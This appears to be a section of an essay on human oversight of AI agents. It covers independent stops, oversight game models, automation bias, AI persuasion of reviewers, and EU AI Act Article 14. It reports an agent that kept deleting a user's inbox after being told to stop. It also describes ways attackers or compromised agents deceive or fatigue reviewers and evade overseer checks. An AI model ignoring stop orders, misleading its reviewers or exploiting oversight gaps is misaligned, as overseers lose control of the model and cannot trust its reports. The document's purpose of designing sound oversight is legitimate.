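Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her order was just another message to the agent, so an independent stop has to act on something that neither the agent nor the overseer controls, for example by revoking the agent's access to the database or cutting off its machine. The overseer may add its own stops but should have no way to lift this one.

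The person who can shut down the agent also needs a way to learn that something is wrong. If their only alerts come from the overseer, they won't hear about the cases it misses. A separate database alarm that goes off when an unusual number of records disappears could wake the engineer even if the overseer had approved every command.

People can also set limits in advance, as many of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* do, but these limits help only if they are firm. A third group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who were asked to approve every action. Their "never" rules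 blocked every overreaching action they covered. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the count of what each rule did.

### When asking a person is worth the cost

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and adds a penalty for using people's attention. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts the agent or oversees it. The person can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. In the main version, both sides share a score that drops by $\lambda$ for an unsafe action, $c_{\text{ask}}$ each time the agent asks and $c_{\text{over}}$ each time the person oversees.

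Suppose an action is unsafe with probability $p$ and the person catches a share $d$ of unsafe actions. For a single step, asking is worth the cost when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}}}{d\,\lambda}.$$

In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, an unsafe action loses 50 points, and asking and overseeing lose 0.1 each. If the person overseeing catches every unsafe action, the agent should ask whenever an action has more than a 0.4% chance of being unsafe. That threshold rises to about 2.9% if the person catches 13.6% of unsafe actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

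Asking more often can also lower $d$ by tiring the person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and the second guard has the worse outcome. This result comes from a model of fatigue, and the paper didn't test it on people.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking can't make the person worse off. When the agent and the person share a score, this is true almost by definition. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the score, and it doesn't protect against an action the designer forgot to list as unsafe. In their game, the person also has no power over an agent that doesn't ask. They chose this to study the agent's incentives, but a company would want its overseer to be able to step in even when the agent doesn't ask.

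They also trained language models to play the game on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. But the "human" was another language model trained alongside it, so the result shows that two models can learn to coordinate, not how a tired engineer would respond.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies oversight when the human and the AI agent each know something the other doesn't. In one example, a chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent that proposes to rewrite part of the login system. The agent has read the code and knows whether the change will expose a hidden bug, while the executive knows how much she cares about reliability. The change is worth +430 if there is no bug and −840 if there is one, and the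 chance of a bug is 30%.

Without more information, the executive expects the change to be worth $0.7\times 430-0.3\times 840=49$, so she approves it. If she regards the agent's questions as routine, she will approve it even when the agent asks because it has found the bug. Asking then loses 100 and achieves nothing, so the agent goes ahead without asking and customers can't log in. If she and the agent both understand that it asks only when it has found the bug, she can infer the bug from the question and stop the change, and the loss is 100 instead of 840.

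The agent may not know whether she cares about reliability enough to stop the change. Tong shows that asking is still worthwhile if the chance that she does is above $100/840$, or about 12%.

The same figures show why a reviewer might approve everything without being lazy. The executive should stop the change only if the chance of a bug is above $430/(430+840)$, or about 34%. If 1% of proposals have bugs, a question from the agent is strong enough evidence to justify stopping only if the agent asks about no more than roughly 2% of the clean ones. In the earlier example of a million sessions, only 2.3% of the overseer's stops were correct, so a reviewer with the executive's values and no way to investigate would do best to reverse all of them. Reviewers therefore need fewer false stops, and evidence to tell the correct stops from the false ones.

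### Automation bias and persuasion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. A reviewer who sees that the overseer found no problem may look less carefully, and then the second check adds little to the first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a command that uses a token doesn't show who issued the token or why. The paper also cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

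Attackers could try to wear reviewers out with requests, or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A company can rotate its reviewers, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests. It could also have them record their own verdict before they see the overseer's, which takes longer but keeps the overseer's verdict from influencing theirs.

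A reviewer who talks with the agent or the overseer may also be persuaded by it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' views on British policy questions in text conversations. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

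The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems provided. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which conversations contained more inaccurate claims.

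The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but this wouldn't help a reviewer who has to decide within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as a possible target of persuasion but didn't test any. An engineer with database access can check a claim in ways that aren't available to someone discussing immigration policy in a chat window. Still, a company could reasonably limit an agent's message to its reviewer to a few short fields and have the surrounding software supply the evidence. This would reduce the agent's influence but not remove it, since the coached debaters were persuasive too.

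### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, interrupt it, and stay aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

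These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, although an agent that manages an electricity network might be. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the person must catch, so a reviewer could have every power on the list and still approve 97% of requests.

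### Is human review a formality?

A person may add little to a classifier's checks when approving single commands. If a person had checked every command in Anthropic's study alongside the classifier, the two together would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

People in the same study tended to miss the commands that the classifier missed, probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to anyone who has only the text to go on. This is evidence against the usual argument for keeping people even if they catch little, which is that their errors are independent of the model's. People blocked 13.6% of the commands overall, so if their errors were independent, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed. They caught six, or 5%, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If each command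 was a separate piece of evidence, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Knowing something the model doesn't helps make a reviewer's errors independent of the model's, but being human isn't enough on its own. Most of the mistakes auto mode's classifier made were about what the user had agreed to, which the user can settle immediately. An engineer who reads "the agent wants to use a token issued for the billing system" knows whether they allowed it, while a paid tester looking at the same command can only guess. The owner of a database may also notice missing records that never appeared in the agent's log.

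If a provider updates the model behind an overseer, every company that uses it may get a more lenient overseer at the same time. A human auditor could notice the difference, because people's standards don't all change at once.

When people's attention is limited, a company would therefore do better to ask them a few questions they are well placed to answer than to show them every command. Claude Code users seem to give larger decisions more thought. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people are reading the plans.
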